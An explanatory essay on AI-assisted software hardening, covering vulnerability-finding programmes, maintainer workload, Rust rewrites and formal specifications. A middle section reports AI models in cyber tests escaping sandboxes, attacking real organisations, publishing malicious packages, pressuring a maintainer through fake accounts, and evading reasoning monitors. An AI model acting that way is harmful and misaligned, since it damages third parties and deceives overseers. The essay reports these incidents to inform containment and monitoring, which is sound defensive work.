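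OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra but didn't reserve it for defenders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a broad release on 3 September, with training to refuse harmful requests and monitors that can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI did restrict advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak, a programme with two levels of approval that OpenAI set up partly because defenders kept running into refusals. The Blue level covers work such as reviewing code and checking patches, and the Red level adds advanced testing and vulnerability research.

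By the end of November, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only to organisations with Red approval. Individuals could apply for Blue but not for Red. This is a sensible way to stop strangers from using the model to write exploits, but much critical software depends on individual volunteers. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may find it harder to get the best tools than a large bank does.

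### A prover that can do little else

For the proof-writing role, developers could try to avoid dual use by training a model that proves theorems and isn't much good at anything else. Yudkowsky thought such a system might be easier to build than other superhuman AI, and Leanstral, the small model that Buterin tried, is a modest step in that direction. If someone stole a specialised prover, or connected it to the internet by mistake, it would probably be bad at breaking into computer systems, so its owners could be less careful with it.

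However, general models may be better at proofs than specialised ones. The closest comparison comes from biology, where Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Its Mythos-class models, which it had not specifically trained for the task, did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins. This is weak evidence about proofs, because a proof checker shows exactly whether each attempt is correct, which makes specialised training much easier than in biology.

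A good software prover would also be able to find some flaws, though it might lack any knowledge of how to use them against a protected machine. To prove that the booking form never writes outside its 64 places, it has to track what each line does to the count. If the proof fails, the line where it gets stuck is often the line with the mistake.

A specialised model isn't necessarily harmless either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber specialises in security, and OpenAI restricts it more tightly than most of its general models. A specialised prover is worth using wherever it is good enough, but it can fill only one of the five roles. The other four will still need models that understand attacks.

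### The tests that reached real systems

An AI tester can reach real systems outside its test, as incidents disclosed in 2026 showed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among test runs that the first search had missed.

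The models in Anthropic's cases didn't have to break out, because a mistake in the set-up had left the internet open. Each was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a fictional company's machine and retrieves a hidden piece of data. The models had been told there was no internet access. They also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

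They behaved differently once they were outside. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into systems unrelated to the test, then realised they were real and stopped. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, it had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

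In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. But in September, after closer study, it identified two failures in the models themselves. They tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue (biased reasoning), and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task (recklessness).

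The September conclusion rests on better evidence. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed what it could see. Making it clearer that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so nobody knows how often they would take such an action on real systems.

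In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no cooperation between AIs, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Those findings are reassuring, but they don't cover a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Testers there had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says that no real-world harm resulted.

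### What follows for each role

A tester for hardening works under much the same conditions as those models. It has orders to break in, it runs for hours, and it often runs without the usual safeguards, because those would stop it from writing exploits. After the incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It asked outside testers to add others:

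- no internet access by default, with a check of the isolation before every evaluation;
- a clear statement of which targets and actions the test allows;
- a monitor that watches the model's reasoning and actions and ends the run if it goes beyond those limits.

Anthropic also wants limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description turns out to be false, the model has no rule to follow.

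Anthropic's new precaution of asking testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution is hard to apply to hardening. It is meant to address the problem that a model that can't complete its task is more likely to look for a way around it. Engineers can plant a flaw in a test they build, but they can't guarantee that a real program has one to find. As hardening succeeds, more of the AI tester's assignments will have no solution, which will make it more likely to look for a way around them. Engineers can reduce this risk by accepting "no exploit found" as a valid answer, but some AI testers will then give up early.

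The UK case is more relevant to an AI that writes patches. An AI that submits patches to an open-source project is trying to get its code past a maintainer, and Mythos 5 tried to do that dishonestly. The maintainer is a good check only if the AI can't influence them by other means. The AI should therefore return its patch to the people who commissioned the work, under a name that makes the patch's origin clear, and have no way to open accounts or write to anyone else.

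None of the incidents involved a proof writer, and they give little reason to expect a similar accident from one. A proof writer isn't told to attack anything, it needs no network, and the checker removes the need to trust it. A reckless one might swap the theorem for an easier one, as Leanstral did, but that would be a nuisance rather than a break-in. Still, the incidents don't show that a model is safe just because its task is to write a proof. If engineers give Mythos 5 an open internet connection and a set of passwords along with the theorem, it has the same access as an operator. Engineers should also isolate the machine that checks the proofs, because some proof languages can run ordinary programs while they process a file.

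### Whether restricting access is enough

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as failures of containment. He argues that the fundamentals security engineers have relied on for three decades still determine the outcome. Anthropic's account gives this view good support. The company believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned, and it found that its new live monitors reliably catch this sort of behaviour. On this view, people can put a properly contained model to work without first determining its goals.

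The comparison is flawed because the safe is made of software. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, using the same skill that makes a model useful as a tester, so a better tester is also better at escaping. Defenders can respond by hardening the isolation first. Anthropic now has unreleased models try to escape from its own virtual machines so that it can repair the weaknesses they find. That should help, but containing the next model still depends on how thoroughly the last one searched.

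Monitors have a related weakness. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed, and that models from other companies showed similar results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its reasoning reveals, and that it sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to.

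Those results are a reason to want better-behaved models as well as stronger containment, and there has been some progress. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test with that particular failure in mind.

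Permissions also restrict only the AI they are applied to, not a stolen copy or an equally skilled model from a less careful developer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives this as a reason to provide strong models to trusted defenders quickly, before attackers use similar ones on a large scale. Anthropic gave much the same reason for Glasswing. If they are right, keeping a model from defenders also carries a risk, because software flaws remain unfixed while other developers' models improve.

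How much an organisation can restrict an AI's access depends on the AI's role. A proof writer doesn't need the network, so restricting its access is nearly enough on its own. A tester can work inside a strong sandbox, but its skill at finding flaws could help it escape, so its owners have good reason to care how it would behave if the sandbox failed. An operator needs dangerous access to install updates. An organisation can limit that access to one machine or one kind of change and have a person approve each step, but it can't remove the access altogether.

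## Finding and repairing vulnerabilities

Code readers, testers and patch authors share the job of spotting a possible flaw, confirming that it is real, reporting it to the program's maintainers, and fixing it without breaking the program. AI has made the early steps require much less effort but has helped less with the later ones, so maintainers face a growing backlog of newly found flaws.

### From a suspicion to a tested patch

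Suppose an AI receives the code of the clinic's booking program, which it has never seen. It first maps where data comes in from outside, what the program does with that data, and whom the system trusts. Mistakes in this map spoil the later steps. The AI might misjudge whom the system trusts, or it might overlook the page where patients cancel appointments and so never search that page for vulnerabilities.

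Next the AI looks for something suspicious, such as a function that copies the patient's name without checking that it fits in the 64 places available. A failed attempt to prove the function correct can also raise suspicion. But a program can have too many routes to examine them all. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions allow 2^30 routes, which is more than a billion. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that the flaws that matter most tend to lie on the rarest routes, such as error handling or events that must happen in an exact order. He warns that when a search finds nothing, it has often just not reached the flaw. An attacker with a better model may reach flaws that the search missed.

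A suspicion can also be wrong, perhaps because another function has already shortened the name. The AI therefore builds an input that should trigger the flaw, such as a name of 5,000 letters, and runs the program on it, usually with a tool that halts the program at its first illegal use of memory. This rules out most false suspicions. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, who says that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer". But a crash can still be misleading if the AI called the copying function directly, because it may have supplied a name that the real booking page would never let through.

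Someone else should then reproduce the crash on a clean, current copy of the program and check whether anyone has already fixed the flaw. In Project Glasswing, six outside security firms do most of this work. Some flaws are still reported after they have been fixed, because the firms either miss the fix or never check the report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

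The reviewer also rates how serious the flaw is, so that maintainers know what to fix first. AI systems tend to rate flaws too high. Anthropic says that 62.4% of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and that people then assessed, deserved the rating. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German news site's check of the project's figures, cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. A rating that applies to nine in ten flaws is little help in deciding what to fix first. Models probably overrate flaws partly because they can identify what an overflow might do in principle, while maintainers know that hardly anyone turns on the affected feature.

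The next problem is duplicate reports. Two runs of the same model can describe one flaw in different words. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the company's published totals fell in November partly because many flaws it had already reported turned out to be repeats of its own findings. Duplicates can be hard to recognise. The public list of bugs reported by the security company Trail of Bits includes dozens of entries in which a malformed message makes Scapy, a tool for inspecting network traffic, stop recording. A maintainer has to read them to find out whether they are dozens of separate mistakes or a few mistakes with many symptoms.

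Most security patches are small. Livshits points to PatchDB, a collection of past fixes, most of which change only one or two lines. But choosing the right lines is hard. A hurried programmer might set the clinic's web page to refuse more than 64 characters, which stops honest patients but not an attacker who sends a request straight to the server. Or the programmer might add the check to the booking page and forget that the cancellation page uses the same copying function. Both patches leave the function itself vulnerable. The check belongs inside the function, where it protects every page that calls it.

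To test a patch, engineers rerun the triggering input to confirm that it no longer triggers the vulnerability, then run the program's ordinary tests to see whether anything else has broken. Those tests can miss faults. For example, a patch that also rejected accented letters would pass if the test data contained only unaccented names. Livshits describes studies in which language models, asked to repair their own code, sometimes introduced new vulnerabilities into parts that had been safe. Those studies used GPT-4o and similar models, so their error rates are out of date, but the danger remains. It therefore makes sense to try variations on the original trigger and to have a different AI attack the repaired version.

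### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran a two-year contest to test whether machines could complete this whole loop without human help. For the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched the code, built triggering inputs and wrote patches. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. The average cost was about $152 per task, but a task was a piece of code to examine, not a repair. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

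Planting flaws lets organisers count how many the systems miss. The finalists found more than three-quarters of the planted flaws, compared with little more than a third in the semifinal a year earlier. This share can't be calculated for real software, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. But a person thought of each planted flaw, so it may be easier to find than one that has survived decades of review. The contest also judged patches largely by whether they stopped the triggering input from working and passed the tests. A patch can sometimes do both by hiding a symptom without fixing the flaw.

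Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test in which language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. As finding vulnerabilities became easier, other steps became the bottleneck.

### Glasswing as a funnel

By 22 May 2026, six weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these 6,202 and found that 1,587, or 90.6%, were real. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

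The numbers shrink for a different reason at each stage. Reviewers had not yet checked most of the 6,202. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws still to be reported. Only the drop from 530 to 75 came after maintainers received the reports, some of which were very recent.

Reports and patches for flaws of every severity can be compared between May and November. A post on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list preserves the May totals, and Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard gives the November totals.

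| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch roughly doubled, from 6% to 12%, but more than 4,000 reports still lack one.

By November, most of the reports that maintainers had received had not been through the independent review that removes false ones. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers through this route. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once.

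### Why the counts disagree

On 9 November the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It compares 37,966 findings with 217 marked fixed and calls this "a staggering failure". Both numbers come from Anthropic, but they aren't comparable.

The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, which lists each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw that has since been patched, whether or not the maintainer replied. KIberblick compared the two counts and concluded that VulnCheck had chosen the one that made the repair rate look worse. VulnCheck also objects that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November while adding nearly 12,000 findings. That is true of the ledger, but the dashboard's count of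 patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period, so repairs had not stalled.

Dividing the 629 by the 37,966 is unfair to maintainers, because the larger number includes every suspicion the models produced, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Dividing by the 5,087 reported flaws is fairer but still a little harsh, since Anthropic's policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details, and some reports were newer than that. Some maintainers also repair a flaw without announcing it or answering the report, so Anthropic has to search for the patch itself, and it thinks it misses some. VulnCheck's work also suggests that some fixes go uncounted. It traced 442 CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

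Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% applies to the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. The firms review the apparently serious ones first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The rate also includes real flaws that maintainers would probably not count as successes, either because somebody had already reported them or because no attacker could use them, which makes a fix unlikely.

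A "duplicate" in Anthropic's ledger is a flaw that Anthropic itself recorded twice. VulnCheck instead takes the sudden rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as evidence that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports wait. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) adds that the earlier ledger used a different label, so the two totals aren't comparable. VulnCheck's worry is still reasonable, and Anthropic says it sees separate searchers finding the same flaws more often as models improve.

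Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. He takes this to mean that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. Some surely weren't, but the number may also be low because maintainers repaired flaws before attackers heard of them.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models that do the searching, so both have a commercial interest in the dispute. KIberblick observes that the critique ends with an advertisement for VulnCheck's products. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that *Infosecurity Magazine* asked Anthropic about the critique and had received no response by publication on 11 November. Anthropic's definitions of its counts answer part of the criticism, but they don't address the complaint that maintainers are overloaded, which Anthropic had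 itself been making since May.

### Firms that repair their own code

Repairs go much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, companies used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

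Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 were, and outsiders can't inspect private code to see whether the patches were good, so the two numbers aren't a fair comparison. Still, the model can't explain such a large difference, since the companies had the weaker one. A company's engineers can ask the colleague who wrote the code what it is for, change it the same afternoon and run the company's own tests. They don't need to persuade a stranger that the flaw exists. They also fix flaws as part of their job, while many open-source maintainers do it in their spare time.

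Glasswing's larger partners had similar results. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox flaws in a single release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a larger number for Anthropic's own systems, although a "security issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability.

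An AI can help repair thousands of flaws without being as strong as Mythos Preview, which is fairly good news for hardening by limited AI. But someone with the authority to accept a repair still has to do so, and for open-source software that person is often a volunteer.

### The maintainers

By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. False reports make up a good part of the burden because they take nearly as long to check as true ones. A volunteer who has ten hours a week and needs two hours to check each report would take nine weeks to check 45 reports, not counting the time to write patches.

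Anthropic sent Daniel Stenberg a batch of 45 reports of possible vulnerabilities in curl, the data transfer tool he maintains, which is in a huge number of devices. By early November, the curl project had published 34 of the reports. It had decided that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity ones, and it had yet to judge the other nine. In May, Stenberg had spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one minor vulnerability.

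Anthropic's trial of the same kind of unreviewed report went far better. Professional testers looked at 97 findings that an early version of its scanner had rated high or critical, from 48 projects. They judged that 85 were fit to report, 11 were real but already known, and one was invalid. Arapov also said the reports OpenSSL received were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. Curl's results may have been worse because many people have already searched its code thoroughly, leaving fewer easy flaws to find and so a larger share of false reports. The testers were also judging whether a flaw was real, while Stenberg was judging whether it mattered to curl, and it is the maintainer's verdict that decides whether a flaw is repaired. Even so, 25 decisions about one program are too few to settle anything.

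Some projects have responded by temporarily pausing their security work. Curl took a break in the summer of 2026, which Stenberg called the "Summer of Bliss". The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects and issues CVE records for them, followed its example. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, describes how the foundation's security team stopped all work from 17 September to 6 October except watching for emergencies, and none came. The team published three CVE records in 2025 but had reached 146 by late October 2026. It published 34 in September, its highest monthly total, despite being away for nearly half the month. Gascón says that unpaid volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript, and that the team will probably take another break around the end of the year.

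The break seems to have done no harm, but its safety depended on luck as well as planning. If attackers had begun using a serious flaw that week, the foundation would have had to call tired people back. Since 26 October, curl has tried a more lasting change, accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, like any other bug. This saves the work of keeping those flaws secret but lets attackers see them before a patch exists.

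Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 maintainers will have 30 days before Anthropic publishes a high or critical flaw, and 45 days for any other, instead of 90. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another soon will, so during a three-month wait attackers may know about a flaw while the people who could defend themselves do not. It will allow more time where a repair is unusually slow, as with critical infrastructure. It also admits that it has not published some serious flaws that are already past the 90-day deadline, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days.

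The argument about secrecy is sound, but a deadline doesn't give maintainers more time to fix flaws. In May, Anthropic said that high and critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, which makes 30 days seem like enough. But that average can include only flaws that had been patched, and those still waiting may be the hardest to fix or belong to the busiest projects. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project, and to include a patch where it can.

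Its other answer is OSS Scanner, which sends reports to open-source projects that ask for them as soon as the model produces them. Maintainers can say which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports. Unreviewed reports have no deadline. Maintainers take over the review work, so Anthropic's reviewers are no longer a bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so most of the benefit will go to the projects with the least need for help.

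Some evidence suggests that more careful reports lead to more repairs. In KIberblick's small search, people check every finding and include a demonstration before any maintainer sees it. KIberblick has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Trail of Bits, whose system came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, attaches proposed patches to most of the bugs on its list. Of 2,036 potential bugs in 70 programs, maintainers had accepted fixes for 466, or 23%, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. Both rates are higher than Glasswing's 12%, but the projects and the time allowed differ, and each organisation reported its own results.

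Better patches from AI would save maintainers the time of writing them, but maintainers would still have to decide whether to trust each one. Another AI could make that decision, which may work well for projects with good tests and small patches. But the maintainer is the main safeguard against a bad patch, whether the AI that wrote it was careless or, like Mythos 5 in the UK incident, dishonest. A maintainer with 45 reports to review will read each patch less closely, so sending maintainers too many patches weakens the check that makes it reasonable to let an AI write them.

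### Rewriting in a memory-safe language

Engineers can rewrite a program in a memory-safe language instead of patching its flaws one at a time. Most proposals favour Rust. Its compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, rejects many kinds of memory mistake, and checks in the running program catch most of the rest. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which they sometimes need for controlling hardware or calling older code.

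About two-thirds of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard in November were for memory errors of this sort, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after the program had released it. A proper rewrite would remove most of those errors but leave the other flaws in place. One of the worst flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It let an attacker forge the certificate that a browser uses to recognise a bank's website. The library omitted a necessary check, and a faithful translation into Rust would omit it too.

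The best evidence from practice comes from Android. Google has said that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Google achieved this mostly by writing new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and it left most of the old code alone. New code has the most flaws because people have had the least time to find them, so preventing new ones brought the total down.

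This supports using memory-safe languages more than it supports mass rewriting. If old code becomes safer with age, translating it is an expensive way to remove the few flaws that remain. However, Google measured that improvement when mostly people and fuzzers were looking for flaws. Mythos Preview has since found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which suggests that old code is less safe than its record implies once better tools search it. The case for rewriting it is therefore stronger than it was in 2024.

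Two American projects aim to translate old code into Rust. DARPA announced TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, in 2024 to automate the translation and produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. Existing tools can translate C mechanically, but much of the resulting Rust sits in unsafe blocks and is little safer than the original. In 2025 Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed the "Great Refactor" for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. They want a new organisation to use AI to convert 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust before 2030, for about $100 million.

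That comes to a dollar a line, which is extremely cheap for critical software. An AI could plausibly write a line of Rust for much less, so the price depends mainly on how much checking each line needs. The price also depends on whether the maintainers want the result. They only have to read two lines to accept a patch, but if they accept a rewrite, they have to maintain a whole program they didn't write, perhaps in a language they don't know. If they refuse, somebody else has to maintain the new version and persuade users to switch.

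A rewrite can also introduce mistakes that the original never had. In October 2025 the Linux distribution Ubuntu tried to make computers safer by replacing a set of basic commands, written in C decades earlier, with new versions in Rust. The new "date" command ignored an option for reading the time a file was last changed. Ubuntu's update system relied on that option, so some machines stopped checking automatically for updates, including security patches. The mistake broke no rule of memory safety. People, not an AI, had written the new commands, and they fixed the mistake quickly.

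Engineers can look for such mistakes by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing what they do. AI makes this easier by generating millions of inputs, but the comparison can miss differences on rarely used paths through the code, just as a search can miss flaws there. The two programs may also need to behave differently on some inputs. If a patient types 5,000 letters into the name field of the clinic's form, the old program overwrites its memory, and the new one should not. Somebody has to decide whether the new program should reject the name, shorten it or stop running, and write that decision down.

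## Writing down what the software must do

Once people decide what the booking form should do with an over-long name, that decision becomes part of the form's specification. A proof that software meets its specification is only as useful as the specification, and a specification can look sensible and still allow a vulnerability.

### Three specifications for one program

Suppose a program receives messages over a network. Each message begins with a number n, followed by n bytes of data, called the payload. The program copies the payload into a buffer that has room for 256 bytes. The sender chooses n, and the programmer forgot to check it, so an n above 256 overflows the buffer, as in the clinic's booking form.

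The table compares this vulnerable program with a repaired one, which rejects any message where n is above 256, and a useless one, which rejects every message.

| Specification | Vulnerable program | Repaired program | Useless program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes outside the buffer | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Never writes outside the buffer, and returns the payload whenever n is at most 256 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
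| Assuming n is at most 256, never writes outside the buffer | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The requirement never to write outside the buffer exposes the vulnerability, but the useless program also meets that requirement. An AI asked to repair the program could therefore return the useless version with a valid proof. Requiring the program to return the payload whenever n is at most 256 rules that out.

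The assumption in the last row removes this protection, because the proof then covers only messages where n is at most 256. The vulnerable program already handles those safely, but an attacker can send a message with a larger n.

Programmers call an assumption about the input a precondition and a requirement on the result a postcondition. Preconditions are useful inside a program. The function that copies the bytes may assume that n is at most 256, as long as the verifier requires a proof that this is true at every call. But an attacker can send any message, so where messages arrive from outside, the specification has to cover all possible messages.

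Some specifications, called vacuous, rule out no programs. If the precondition requires n to be below 10 and above 20, no message meets it, so every program passes. A postcondition that is always true, such as "the result is either empty or not empty", has the same effect. Weak specifications are harder to spot because they do rule out some wrong programs. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, which doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

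Even the best specification in the table doesn't define "the payload" for a message that is shorter than its stated length. Suppose a message has a stated length of 200 bytes but contains only 10. A faulty program copies those 10 bytes and then the next 190 in memory, which could include a password. The program has written nothing outside the buffer, and the specification doesn't settle whether it has returned "the payload". The Heartbleed flaw, which engineers found in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014, leaked data in much this way.

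### From "no crash" to secrecy

The least demanding specifications require that a program never crashes, or that it is memory-safe. These requirements overlap, but neither implies the other. A program can write outside its buffer and keep running, and a memory-safe program can stop with an error.

Engineers can reuse both specifications for almost any program because they depend on the programming language, not on what the program is for. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. Wherever an operation could go wrong, SPARK's proof tool generates a statement to prove, for example that a position in a list exists or that a sum isn't too large to store. It works the same way for a booking form and a video decoder. This helps explain how Anthropic and Theorem could prove no-crash properties for 123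 libraries in one project. People still have to decide a few things, such as which inputs an attacker controls and whether a deliberate stop counts as a crash.

Full functional correctness means that the program does the right thing for every input. Writing down what the right thing is takes a few lines for the message program, but other small components can require a surprising number of decisions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), published by the company Runtime Verification, gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, engineers must decide, among other things, whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations happen in a single step.

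Philipp's agents proved functional correctness for components whose purpose was simple enough to write down, such as the AES cipher and several hash functions. For whole network protocols, including the one that secures web connections, they proved only that the code had no run-time errors.

Secrecy needs a different kind of specification, because a program can return the right answer every time and still leak a key through the time it takes to answer. To rule out such leaks, the specification has to compare two runs and require that an attacker observe no difference when only the secret differs between them. Somebody has to decide which data are secret, what an attacker can observe, and which leaks are acceptable. A login page, for instance, has to reveal whether a password was correct. Philipp checked the timing of several ciphers with measurement tools but did not prove that it leaks no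 secrets.

Unlike memory safety, functional correctness and secrecy have to be specified separately for each program. If people have to write all of these specifications, a shortage of specification writers will replace the shortage of proof specialists, so it matters how well AI can write them.

### How well AI writes specifications

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to turn 581 problem descriptions from Codeforces, a programming contest site, into specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. They tested whether the specifications accepted valid inputs and correct answers and rejected invalid inputs and wrong answers. Many of the test cases came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right, and two other leading models got 57.8% and 51.1%.

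The wrong specifications left out necessary assumptions about the input, accepted wrong answers, or rejected correct ones. The researchers illustrate this with a program that must find the first occurrence of a number in a sorted list. If the specification requires only that the number is at the returned position, it is too weak, because it also accepts a later occurrence. If it assumes that the list has no repeated numbers, it excludes valid inputs.

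GPT-5.3 Codex made many of these mistakes on problems it could program correctly. The researchers could compare 187 of its wrong specifications with its ordinary programming on the same problems, and it had written a working program for 153 of them. Newer models would probably score higher on the whole test, as they do in mathematics.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into the proof language Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also meant the same as the original, according to two AI judges. (Tolmach and Klaus quote earlier figures from the same study, 89.5% and 60.5%.) Human reviewers confirmed that about four-fifths of the rejected translations were wrong.

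The agent could read Lean's error messages and try again. Across different versions of the agent, this feedback raised the share of well-formed statements by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points came from statements the judges rejected. An agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear may also change the statement's meaning.

In the same study, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations each model produced in one attempt without tools, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. A further AI review, in which Opus 5.5 took part, found real mistakes in only 4 of the 54 well-formed translations that the judge had rejected. The models may have seen the textbooks in training, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, but the problem has clearly shrunk for short mathematical statements.

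### When the claim is false

In hardening, the claim that a program is safe is often false, whereas textbook theorems are nearly always true. A good specification therefore has to allow for that claim to be proved false.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight AI systems kept false claims false when translating them into Lean, a formal language. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems, made a subtly false copy of each, and had the systems translate both versions. An automated prover then tried to prove or refute the translations. If a system turned a false step into a provable statement, it had silently corrected the mistake.

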